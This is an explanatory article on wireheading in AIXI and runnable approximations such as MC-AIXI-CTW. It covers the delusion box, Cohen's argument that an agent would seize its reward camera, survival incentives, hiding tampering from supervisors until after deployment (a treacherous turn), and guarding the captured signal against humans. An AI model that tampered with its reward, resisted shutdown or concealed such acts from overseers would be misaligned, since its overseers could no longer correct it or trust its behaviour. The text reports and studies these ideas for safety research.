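# Wireheading in computable approximations of AIXI

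## AIXI, its reward signal and wireheading

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 and developed it in his 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The agent starts with almost no knowledge of the world it will face. It considers every world that a computer program could simulate and acts to maximize the reward it expects. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but researchers have built simplified versions that can run, including one that runs in a web browser.

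Reward has to reach an agent through some channel, such as a sensor, a counter or a person with a button. An agent built only to maximize reward may then get more of it by taking over the channel than by doing the work its designers intended. Researchers call this wireheading, and it is a long-standing worry about such agents. Theorists have argued about it mostly for ideal agents, but researchers can also watch for it in the runnable versions of AIXI.

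### The loop and the decision rule

AIXI is a reinforcement learning agent, which means it learns from rewards rather than from worked examples. In each cycle the agent takes an action, such as moving a limb, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. These are the only signals they exchange. Nonzero rewards can be rare. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of chess, where the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

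At step *t*, AIXI picks its action by the following rule, here in the notation of Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} [r_t + \cdots + r_{t+m}] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and *q* is a program that might be the environment. The last sum covers every program that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards received so far and would go on to produce one particular imagined future. Each program has a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. This preference for simple explanations comes from Ray Solomonoff's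 1960s theory of prediction. AIXI learns only by dropping programs from the sum when their output contradicts the history.

The square bracket adds up the rewards in the imagined future, out to a planning horizon of *m* steps. To its left are alternating maximums and sums. Each maximum selects the best available action on one of the agent's turns, and each sum averages over the observations and rewards that the environment might return. The agent can therefore choose an action that brings little immediate reward if it leads to better options later, or one that is useful only for gathering information. The rule contains no description of a task, and *r* is whatever number the agent receives as its reward.

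Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, the master's thesis behind the browser program AIXIjs, places AIXI in a family of agents that differ in what they know at the start. AIμ has a perfect model of the true environment, μ, so it has nothing to learn and only needs to plan. AIξ has a list of candidate environments, its model class, and a weight $w_\nu$ for each candidate ν. It predicts with the weighted average

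$$\xi(e \mid h, a) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu \, \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

where *e* is the next observation and reward, *h* the history and *a* the action. After seeing *e*, the agent multiplies each weight by ν(*e*)/ξ(*e*). This is Bayes' rule, and it shifts belief toward the candidates that gave *e* a better-than-average chance. Then the agent plans as though ξ were the real environment. AIXI is the AIξ whose model class holds all computable environments, with weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where *K*(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that describes ν.

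A theorem that Veness and colleagues adapt from Hutter's book gives a reason to trust such an average. If the true environment is in the class, the total expected squared error of the predictions never exceeds −ln $w_\mu$, however many steps the agent takes. For a hundred equally weighted candidates, this bound is about 4.6. If the true environment is missing, the bound may not hold, and a candidate that starts with zero weight keeps zero weight whatever the agent sees. The bound also covers only predictions for the actions the agent takes. AIXI can settle on a way of acting that looks good enough and stop exploring, as Aslanides notes, so even the ideal agent may never discover a source of reward that it has not tried.

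### What an approximation has to replace

A working version has to replace both parts of the rule, which Veness and colleagues call learning (weighing all programs) and planning (searching through future actions).

No computer can do AIXI's learning exactly. AIXI would need to know what every program outputs, but some programs run forever without producing the next symbol, and no general method can distinguish those from programs that are merely slow. In 2012 Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm could keep revising its answer and would eventually be right, though nobody could say when. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that the standard definition is not even limit-computable. One reason is that two actions can have exactly equal value. Either choice would be harmless, but establishing that they are equal can take forever. Another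 is that the usual formula for an infinite horizon counts only futures in which the interaction never stops. An agent that uses a revised formula and accepts actions within a small margin of the best is limit-computable. For AIμ, which knows its environment, the nearly optimal version is fully computable, so most of the difficulty comes from prediction.

Planning is possible in principle, but a full search takes too much computation to be practical. Its running time grows as (number of actions × number of possible percepts)*ᵐ*, where a percept is a pair of observation and reward and *m* is the number of steps searched. The maze world in AIXIjs has 5 actions and 48 possible percepts, so a search six steps deep would, counted naively, have 240⁶ branches, or about 190 trillion.

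Runnable versions of AIXI replace the class of all programs with a smaller model class, and they sample a limited number of futures out to a short horizon instead of doing the full search. MC-AIXI-CTW, built by Veness and colleagues, predicts with context tree weighting, a method from data compression, and plans with a tree search called ρUCT. AIXIjs uses the same tree search but predicts with models made specially for its mazes.

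### Wireheading and badly written rewards

The word "wireheading" comes from a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current themselves. The rats kept doing so and even forgot to eat and sleep, according to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019). In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) saw an exact parallel in the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an artificial agent rewrite its own inputs.

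An artificial agent wireheads when it controls the reward signal, or the process that produces it, instead of doing the task that the designers meant the reward to measure. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task. The two can differ because someone designed the reward badly or because the agent interfered with it.

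Suppose a parent pays a child for every page read, as recorded in a reading log. A child who picks picture books with four words to the page is exploiting a badly written rule, because the log is accurate but the parent chose the wrong thing to pay for. Writing invented page counts in the log is wireheading, because the payments are then based on false information, even if the rule is a good one.

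Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, distinguish bad reward rules from wireheading in much the same way. They add that a bad rule should be replaced with a better one, while preventing wireheading requires a design in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it.

Definitions of wireheading vary. Africa and Ting treat it as one kind of reward hacking, a wider term for scoring well in ways the designers did not want. The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves the word for direct interference with the reward signal and uses separate names for tampering with the reward function and with its inputs. The broad sense suits AIXI better, since its rule responds only to the number it receives, regardless of where that number was altered. Some cases are hard to classify under any definition. Another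 post, *Defining AI wireheading*, imagines a system meant to raise air pressure. Building small domes around the barometers and pumping air into them would be wireheading. The system could also fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, which would actually raise the pressure. The post expresses doubt about calling this wireheading, though nobody wanted that outcome either.

Africa and Ting derive the incentive in a few lines of algebra. Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1 and that each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor γ, which is less than 1. Suppose also that one action, available in every state, manipulates the measurement and always yields 1, while doing the task yields at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is less than 1. Manipulating forever is worth 1/(1−γ), the maximum possible value. Doing the task for one step and then following the best possible behavior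 is worth at most $r_{\text{task}}$ + γ/(1−γ). Manipulating forever is therefore worth at least 1 − $r_{\text{task}}$ more, whatever the value of γ.

The proof is sound, but it assumes that the manipulating action is always available, and the lemma describes the optimal policy rather than the process of finding it. The result therefore doesn't directly apply to a program that must first discover the opportunity to manipulate and then travel to it.

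According to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hutter's 2005 book already discussed the possibility that AIXI would manipulate or threaten the people who give it reward. But when Hutter asked in 2012 whether AIXI would take drugs, by which he meant hack its reward system, he answered "Likely no", reasoning that this would lead to the agent's death and therefore to little reward in the long run. He referred readers to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's paper on the delusion box for another view.

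### An agent outside its world

AIXI is a dualistic agent, meaning that it exists outside its environment and exchanges only actions, observations and rewards with it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and works the controller but never has to think about his own brain as part of the game. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that events in the environment can change what AIXI does next but cannot overwrite its policy, the fixed rule that turns a history into an action.

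AIXI is uncomputable, and its guarantees cover only environments that a computer could at least approximate, so AIXI cannot be part of any environment they cover. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if one AIXI meets another, the second falls outside the set of environments that the first considers. A real machine's memory and processor are part of the world it acts on, so theorists have proposed several embedded variants of AIXI. One of them, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment.

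AIXI can wirehead even though it is outside the world, because its reward comes from the environment, and whatever computes that reward is part of the environment too. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* holds that tampering with the reward function, or with the signal going into the learning algorithm, arises only for embedded agents. This is right about anything on the agent's own side of the border with the environment. Demski and Garrabrant imagine programmers who press a button whenever AIXI does something they like. To AIXI, the button and the programmers are both part of the unknown program *q*. If some course of action leads to a permanently pressed button, that future has a very high total reward, and the rule favors it for the same reason it would favor winning at chess.

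Dualism prevents AIXI from representing damage to itself, such as a future in which grabbing the button also ruins its own reasoning.

### From the ideal agent to a small board

Experimenters usually study such questions in a gridworld, a board of squares on which a simulated agent moves one square at a time. In the gridworld that Everitt and colleagues use, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. In the maze that Aslanides built, a square can be empty, a wall, a trap or a dispenser. The agent perceives only which of its four neighboring squares are walls. A dispenser looks like an empty square until it gives a reward, which it does with a fixed probability.

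Most of the AIXIjs maze demonstrations use a model class in which the agent knows the maze's layout and is uncertain only about the dispenser's location. The class contains one candidate environment for each possible location, so a ten-by-ten board gives at most a hundred. Listing every possible maze would be more natural, but even a six-by-six board where each square is either a wall or empty has 2³⁶ layouts, about 70 billion, which is more than a laptop's memory can hold.

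An agent this limited could fail to wirehead for reasons unrelated to good design. The opportunity might lie beyond its planning horizon, or be absent from every model in its class or from the few futures it samples. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a related distinction between a simple learner, which may merely associate reward with pleasing people, and one that understands where the reward comes from and so has reason to target that source. Demski and Garrabrant likewise warn that a measure of success can look sound under weak optimization but fail when optimization is strong enough.

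A conclusion proved for AIXI, which considers every computable environment, may not hold for a program that searches only a few steps ahead with a small set of hypotheses. In a small enough environment, though, a short search may be enough for the program to wirehead.

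## What theory predicts an ideal reward-maximizing agent will do

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, introduced the delusion box to represent any shortcut that gives a capable agent high scores its designers never intended, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers reward. They asked which kinds of agent would use such a box and what those agents would do afterwards. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, asked how an agent would come to see its reward as something it could take control of. Their answers are specific enough to compare with the behavior of small programs.

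### The delusion box

Everything the agent observes first passes through the box, which the agent can program. Each of the agent's actions consists of an ordinary action, which affects the world, and a program, which the box runs on whatever the world sends back. At the start, the program leaves observations unchanged. The agent is not told any of this, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to believe the box exists with a high enough probability for their argument to hold.

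They compared four agents, all variations on AIXI. Each maximizes expected utility, where utility is a score that depends on the history so far. The agents differ in what gives them utility and in how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Weight on the future | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing | The reward in its latest observation, from 0 to 1 | Equal for the next *m* steps, then zero | Yes |
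| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a fixed goal, once at most | Halves with each step of delay | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | Equal for the next *m* steps, then zero | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many candidate environments as possible | Only the moment *m* steps ahead counts | Not consistently |

The reward-maximizing agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to replace that number with 1, the maximum, at every step. Let *P* be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than *P*, since it pays 1 whenever the box is really there. Leaving it alone is worth less than *P*·r̄ + (1 − *P*), even on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay full reward. The agent therefore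 starts using the box no later than when

$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

An agent that expects half the maximum reward from honest work will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box works. One that expects 90% of the maximum may wait until it is about 91% sure. As long as honest work yields less than the maximum reward, the threshold stays below 100%, so enough evidence will always lead the agent to use the box.

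The goal-seeking agent can fake the observations that would satisfy its goal, and it does so when faking is quicker than achieving the goal honestly. Its utility halves with every step, so if faking takes 3 steps and honest success takes 10, it will fake if the probability that faking works is above 1 in 128. The prediction-seeking agent can make the box show it something predictable forever. It will probably do this before it understands the world, since learning that the box exists takes fewer mistakes than learning the details of the complicated world behind it.

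The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception because it learns nothing about the world behind the box from the output of its own program, so steady use of the box would only hinder its learning. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows its environment, and they only expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. The agent does behave as intended, but designers who wanted something other than learning would still have to find a way to specify that goal.

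The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, so they can no longer see the real environment. The reward maximizer overwrites only its reward, a single number. It can still observe the world and reason about it, so it could notice a threat to the delusion box. The comparison with a drug addict tends to obscure this.

### From maximum reward to survival

Up to this point the agents are immortal and have nothing to lose by using the box. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau place the agent's program in the environment, which can read and overwrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs the program. They compare the reward maximizer with a survival agent, which gets utility 1 at each step if its original program is intact and 0 otherwise.

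The argument uses a special case in which the environment can replace the agent's program with only one alternative, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. A reward maximizer that knows its environment will set the box to output 1. It then gets a reward of 1 as long as its program survives and 0 once the simpleton takes over, which matches the survival agent's utility. Since both agents also weigh the future in the same way, they make the same choices.

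The equivalence depends on what the replacement does. If the new program left the box set to 1, the reward would keep coming and the agent would have no reason to resist. Ring and Orseau think the result has a more general meaning and that a learning agent would end up behaving the same way, but they argue for this informally. Throughout the paper they offer "statements" and "arguments", and they give proofs only where they can.

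The result does help assess Hutter's 2012 answer that AIXI would probably not take drugs because they would kill it. An agent that expects one hack to destroy it will avoid that hack, but this gives it no reason to avoid a safer one. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might look for a safe state, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, before using the box. They also show that the risk of modification can end exploration. If an environment might delete the agent's program for one step whenever it takes a certain action, a survival agent that finds this likely enough never tries the action again, and so never learns whether the danger has passed.

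### The message and what it refers to

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has found the delusion box. Cohen and colleagues instead ask what an agent could conclude about its reward from experience alone. They answer that it can never distinguish the reward signal from what the signal is meant to report. When people send a large reward to show that something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and no observation can prove it wrong.

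Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, software reads the number off the image, and the agent receives it as reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. Under what Cohen calls the distal model, reward equals the number on the box, while under the proximal model it equals the number the camera records. Both models fit every reward so far, because the camera has always recorded the number on the box.

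For AIXI, the distal and proximal models would be two programs that have never made a wrong prediction, so their relative weight still depends only on their lengths. To tell them apart, the agent has to make their predictions differ, which it could do by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, ruling out the distal model. No similar test can rule out the proximal model, because all reward reaches the agent through the camera. After this test, the agent plans to control what the camera sees.

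*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as highly uncertain at first about both the reward function and how the environment works. It would have to learn both from experience.

Designers might try to keep the agent from inferring the proximal model by showing it sheets of paper during training and pressing a button to signal that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the proximal model still fits with a small amendment, that reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. He leaves open whether many such measures could make the model so complicated that the agent would ignore it.

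The full argument needs six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in the Hear This Idea interview:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information, so it runs a test when the answer is worth the cost.
3. It does not start with a very strong bias toward the distal model.
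4. Testing the two models costs it little.
5. Its possible actions are rich enough that some plan would give it lasting control of its reward, even against human opposition.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can usually beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

Under assumptions 1 to 4, the agent runs the experiment and then wants control of the camera. The other two assumptions concern whether it would get that control at humanity's expense.

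Cohen expects assumption 3 to fail for a chess program because "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one in which a computer on Earth is simulating a chess game and judging the result. Moving pawns is also a poor way to test which is true. AIXI halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so if the proximal program is 20 bits longer than the distal one, it has about a millionth of the weight. A test that gives up one unit of reward is then worth running only if control of the camera would yield more than about a million extra units later.

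The planning horizon therefore matters as much as the bias. A very long horizon can justify testing even a remote possibility. Cohen accepts that the argument would not apply to a sufficiently short-sighted agent, which can lack a reason to test at all because any experiment uses up a larger share of the time it cares about. He has also designed an agent that violates assumption 2, though he doubts that ordinary progress would produce one by accident. Assumption 5 could fail if the person giving the rewards stayed in a sealed room with the agent and the agent cared only about rewards it received before the door opened.

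In the small versions of AIXI, whether assumption 3 holds is largely up to the programmer. A proximal model missing from the model class has zero weight forever, however far ahead the agent plans. If the programmer includes one, it can start out as likely as any other model.

### Why the agent would guard the signal

After an agent takes control of the camera that supplies its reward signal, it still has reason to act, because someone might take the camera back. An agent that maximizes expected reward gains a little by cutting the risk of losing the signal from one in a million to one in ten million, and its rule does not penalize the energy it uses to do so. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the researchers' article for general readers in The Conversation, describes an agent that fortifies its camera against asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling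 humans. Such an agent would compete with people for all usable energy.

The podcast's host asked why such an agent wouldn't just change a number in its own memory, which sounds far easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that people would notice the hack and shut the agent down the next day. To get lasting reward, the agent must also protect itself from interference. An agent that can't yet defeat its supervisors therefore has good reason not to tamper where they might see it. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same danger as a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well during training and plans to take control after deployment. Good behavior under supervision is thus weak evidence against the theory. Wireheading should be easier to see in a simulated maze with no supervisors, where the agent has no reason to hide it.

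*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), a purely theoretical paper, argues that AIXI-like agents acquire power even when it brings no immediate advantage in reward. If that is right, an experimenter who sees an agent gathering power cannot assume that it is protecting a reward signal it has captured. A fair test would need a specific threat to the signal and an action the agent can take to reduce that threat.

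### Replies to the argument

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) disputes the assumption that an agent trained with reward will want reward. Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot gets reward for putting trash in a can, training reinforces its thoughts about trash, but not necessarily thoughts about reward. By the time the robot understands that a button produces the reward, it may well decide not to press it, because pressing it would turn the robot into one that no longer puts trash away. Turner adds that theorems guaranteeing reward-maximizing behavior don't apply to real agents, because the theorems require the agent to try every action at least once, and a real AI that did so would quickly kill itself.

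Turner clarified in 2023 that the post addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behavior directly rather than planning with a model of the world. He agrees with the pessimists that AIXI itself "will always kill you and then wirehead forever", unless its reward is something like a constant. He thinks this has no practical relevance, because as far as he knows no real system trained with reward becomes AIXI in the limit. His objection doesn't apply to the runnable versions of AIXI, which search at every step for the action with the highest predicted reward.

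In the interview, Cohen responds to this criticism that an agent facing one unfamiliar video game after another must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what it should do, and that it can interfere with whatever it observes. Turner also notes that natural selection favored reproductive success without producing people who care about it above all else. Cohen thinks this is because evolution is slow. Natural selection acts only on what really happens and has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a learning algorithm with a model of the world can practice on situations that have never occurred. This dispute is about how training shapes an agent's goals, whereas AIXI's goal is part of its definition.

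Other researchers accept that a reward maximizer would wirehead, and propose agents that maximize something else. An ordinary agent predicts what its reward device will output in each possible future. Daniel Dewey's "observation-utility" agent, as Demski and Garrabrant describe it, instead uses the device as it is now to score each future it predicts. A plan to hack the device scores badly, because the high numbers a hacked device would produce don't raise the score from the current one. Demski and Garrabrant find that this change removes the problem, but somebody still has to put the right goal in the device. If the goal is to satisfy human preferences, the agent might give people a drug that makes them want only the drug.

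Hibbard similarly defines utility in terms of the agent's model of the world, and compares this with his own reasons for not becoming a meth addict: he can foresee that he would stop caring about his health and his wife. His proposal needs an accurate model, but he points out that an agent without one has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, keep the reward signal but treat it as evidence about a hidden utility function, and test this in a toy experiment. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) develops the mathematics for extending AIXI to general utility functions. All these designs change the quantity AIXI maximizes, so they do not affect the prediction about AIXI itself.

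### Can an agent outside its world wirehead?

A more basic objection is that AIXI is dualistic, so it should be unable to reach its own reward system.

The objection fails when the reward system is itself part of the environment, like a button that programmers press. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent may have an incentive to alter the code or output of the program that computes its reward, and that program can run on a machine in the environment. Hibbard imagines an agent that earns reward by helping a human and then operates on the human's brain so that the reward comes whether or not it helps. The delusion box is also part of the environment. Ring and Orseau's argument about which agents would use it holds for an agent entirely outside the environment, and only their survival result requires the agent's program to be inside it.

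The objection is right about the agent's own computation. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, show what the standard model leaves out by adding a rule that lets the environment change the agent's policy:

$$\pi_{t+1} = C_{s_t a_t}(\pi_t)$$

Here π is the policy, *s* is the state of the world, *a* is the agent's action, and *C* describes how that state and action alter the policy. An agent can evaluate a plan by taking into account that the world may later change its policy, or by assuming that it will follow the policy forever. AIXI's rule does something like the latter, because it evaluates actions as if the agent will make the best available choice on every future turn.

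AIXI can learn that the wires to a reward counter matter, because cutting them changes the number it receives. But it cannot represent damage to its own computer as a change in how it will choose later. It might still learn to avoid being switched off if it could predict that reward stops afterwards, but it would treat this as a fact about the outside world. The survival result therefore doesn't carry over directly to AIXI, which should protect its reward channel more reliably than its own computer.

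Recent work describes this limit more precisely but does not remove it. Wyeth and Hutter set out to prove the commonly alleged failures of AIXI as an embedded agent, using a variant that jointly predicts its own actions and percepts from one universal distribution. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that one AIXI falls outside the class of environments that another considers. An AIXI that had to defend its reward against another would therefore plan without a correct model of its opponent.

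### Five predictions

Experimenters can test five predictions on small agents. One failed run would not refute the theory, because AIXI is optimal only on average over all computable environments. As *From AGI to ASI* points out, it does not get the highest reward in every one.

1. The agent prefers the corrupted signal. Given a choice between honest reward and a higher number from a tampered source, it takes the higher number once it is sure enough that the source exists. Ring and Orseau's threshold, 1/(2 − r̄), gives the latest point at which it should switch.

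2. It abandons the task. After the capture, the intended work no longer adds any reward. It may not cost any either, in which case working and idling are tied, and Ring and Orseau's agents break ties by a fixed alphabetical rule. An agent that occasionally does some of the old task by accident would not contradict the theory, but one that gave up reward to do it would.

3. It infers the reward channel from experience. Nobody should have to tell the agent where its reward comes from or what tampering would do. It should form the hypothesis and test it, as in the experiment with the sheet of paper. A run does not test this prediction if the programmer has already written the effect of tampering into the agent's model.

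4. It pursues distant opportunities. Suppose that the task pays r̄ per step, that a corrupted source *d* steps away pays 1 per step, and that the journey pays nothing. If the agent gives equal weight to the next *m* steps, it should go whenever *d* < *m*(1 − r̄). For a task that pays 0.75, a horizon of 100 steps justifies a journey of up to 24 steps, while a horizon of 6 justifies only a single step.

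5. It guards the captured signal. The agent should spend effort on preventing interruptions, even when it already receives the maximum reward. This applies only if something can interrupt the signal and the agent has an action that makes interruption less likely.

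## MC-AIXI-CTW and later approximations in benchmark tests

MC-AIXI-CTW was the first practical agent built directly from AIXI's decision rule, and most later approximations reuse its parts. Veness and colleagues tested it on nine small problems, including mazes, card games and a version of Pacman, and it came close to the best possible score on eight of them. None of the problems let it tamper with its reward, so the scores are not evidence for or against the predictions about wireheading. The agent's design gives some idea of which kinds of tampering it could discover.

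### Prediction with context trees

MC-AIXI-CTW encodes its actions, observations and rewards as bits. In the 4×4 Grid, a maze of 16 squares, two bits encode the agent's move, one encodes the observation and one encodes the reward. To learn about the maze, the agent only has to predict the next observation and reward bits from the bits before them.

The basic ingredient is a count. If a predictor has seen *a* zeros and *b* ones, the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator gives the next bit this chance of being a 1:

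$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}$$

The estimate is 1/2 before any data arrives and drops to 1/4 after a single zero.

The agent keeps separate counts for different contexts (the bits that came just before), because one overall count would miss most patterns. A prediction suffix tree specifies how far back to look. One tree might keep a single count for all bits that follow a 1, but separate counts for bits that follow 00 and bits that follow 10. Looking further back captures more patterns but leaves fewer examples for each count. Context tree weighting (CTW) averages over every tree up to a maximum depth *D*, so the agent doesn't have to choose a single tree. A tree that takes Γ bits to describe starts with a weight of 2^(−Γ), so simple trees get more weight at first, much as short programs do in AIXI.

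Veness and colleagues illustrate this with the history 1001 and a depth of 2, which allows only five trees. The tree that ignores context has a starting weight of 1/2, and the other four have 1/8 each. The first two bits, 1 and 0, serve only as context. The trees have no data yet, so all five assign probability 1/2 to the third bit, which is 0.

The fourth bit follows 00, while the third followed 10. Three of the trees, with a combined weight of 3/4, don't distinguish these contexts. They have already seen a 0 in this situation, so they give a 1 a chance of only 1/4. The other two trees treat 00 as new and give it 1/2. The average is

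$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{5}{16}$$

The fourth bit is a 1. Bayes' rule raises the combined weight from 25% to 40% for the two trees that gave this bit the higher probability.

Listing the trees soon becomes impossible. There are 26 at depth 3 and 458,330 at depth 5, and the agent uses depths of up to 96. CTW gets exactly the same average from one large tree, by storing a weighted probability at each node *n*:

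$$P_w^n = \tfrac{1}{2} P_{kt}^n + \tfrac{1}{2} P_w^{n0} P_w^{n1}$$

The first term is the probability that a single count at this node gives to the bits seen there. The second covers looking one bit further back, which splits the node into two. The deepest nodes use only the count. At the root, the formula gives the probability that the whole mixture assigns to the history. In the example, this probability falls from 1/2 to 5/32 when the fourth bit arrives, and dividing the second number by the first gives the same 5/16. A new bit changes only the nodes along one path, so the work per bit grows in proportion to the depth instead of the number of trees.

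The agent chooses its own actions, so it adds the action bits to the context without trying to predict them. The version in the benchmark tests keeps a separate context tree for each bit of the observation and reward, and it predicts the reward bits in the same way as the observation bits. If some action reliably set the reward bits to their maximum, the agent could learn this just as it learns that bumping into a wall loses points. It would have no theory of why the action worked, because the trees record only which bits tend to follow which. Nothing in them corresponds to the magic box and the camera in Cohen's thought experiment.

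### Planning with sampled futures

The agent's planner, ρUCT, simulates possible futures one at a time, typically 500 before each move. It stores the results in a search tree separate from the context trees.

Each simulation starts from the present and first follows branches that earlier simulations have created. Whenever it is the agent's turn, the search selects the action *a* with the highest value of

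$$\frac{\hat{V}(ha)}{m(\beta - \alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

Here *h* is the history, both real and simulated, and V̂(*ha*) is the average total reward in earlier simulations that took action *a* after *h*. Dividing by the number of remaining steps, *m*, and by the range of possible rewards, β − α, puts this average on a common scale. *T* counts visits, so the second term is large for actions that the search has rarely tried. The search always tries untried actions first. The constant *C* sets the balance between the two terms.

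Suppose *C* is 1 and the search has visited a situation 100 times. It tried one action 90 times, with a scaled average of 0.5, and another 10 times, with a scaled average of 0.3. The first action scores 0.5 + 0.23 = 0.73 and the second scores 0.3 + 0.68 = 0.98, so the search tries the second action next, even though its average so far is lower.

After each imagined action, the agent draws an observation and a reward from its context trees. When the simulation reaches a situation that is not yet in the search tree, the search expands the tree by one node. From there it does a rollout, choosing actions at random until it reaches the planning horizon. It then adds up the reward *R* from the simulation and updates the average at every node it passed through:

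$$\hat{V} \leftarrow \frac{T\,\hat{V} + R}{T + 1}$$

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average. During a simulation, the context trees learn from the imagined observations as if they were real, so the agent can take into account what it would know later. It undoes these changes to the trees before the next simulation. Given unlimited simulations, the averages would converge on the exact values for a search of *m* steps.

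### What the shortcuts cost

AIXI considers every program, no matter how much of the history the program uses. A context tree of depth 96 predicts from only the last 96 bits. That covers 24 steps in the 4×4 Grid, at 4 bits per step, but fewer than four in Pacman, at 26 bits per step. Veness and colleagues expect the agent to do badly wherever such a tree can't predict well, and they consider real images or sound out of reach.

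A short memory would not always prevent wireheading. Suppose the agent broke a reward counter in the grid 30 steps ago, so the counter now always reads 1. The act would have dropped out of the context, but the last 24 rewards would all be 1, and the agent could predict another from these. It would have more trouble with tampering that increases its reward only after a long delay.

Veness and colleagues argue, though not with complete rigor, that MC-AIXI-CTW's average reward can get arbitrarily close to the best possible if the agent runs long enough. Their argument covers only environments in which the agent can recover from every mistake. An irreversible change to the reward signal falls outside this class, because the agent can never go back to ordinary rewards afterwards. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent would find such a change, even one that would greatly increase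 its reward.

A second limitation is the fixed horizon, which in the main tests ranged from 2 steps in a poker game to 12 in the 4×4 Grid. A well-trained agent in the grid averages a reward of about 0.24 per step out of a possible 1. By the earlier formula, *d* < *m*(1 − r̄), it would have reason to travel up to 9 steps to a source that always gives a reward of 1, but no farther, even if the source lasted forever.

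A short horizon also makes the agent explore less. It will run an experiment only if the knowledge is likely to increase its reward within the few steps it looks ahead, whereas AIXI will also experiment for benefits that come much later. Veness and colleagues compensate with random moves. In the grid, 90% of moves are random at first, and the share halves about every 6,900 steps. An agent like this would probably discover tampering by accident, whereas Cohen's argument relies on an agent that sees the value of testing where its reward comes from and plans the test.

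Finally, the agent samples futures instead of checking them all. With four actions per step, there are 4,096 possible sequences of six actions, so 500 purely random simulations have only about an 11% chance of including a particular one. The selection formula does much better once some simulations have found reward, because it steers later ones toward the same branch. But a plan that yields no reward until its last step provides no earlier reward to guide the search.

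### Scores on the test problems

Veness and colleagues let the agent learn with random exploration switched on, then switched exploration off and averaged the reward over 5,000 cycles. The table gives the scores for eight of the problems, along with the experience and search effort used to obtain them.

| Problem | Task | Average reward per cycle | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
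| 1d-maze | Find the right square out of four, with no useful observations | 0.50 | 5,000 | 250 |
| Cheese Maze | Reach the cheese without hitting walls | 1.28 | 2,500 | 500 |
| Tiger | Work out which door hides gold and which a tiger | 1.12 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Extended Tiger | The same, but stand up before opening a door | 3.97 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
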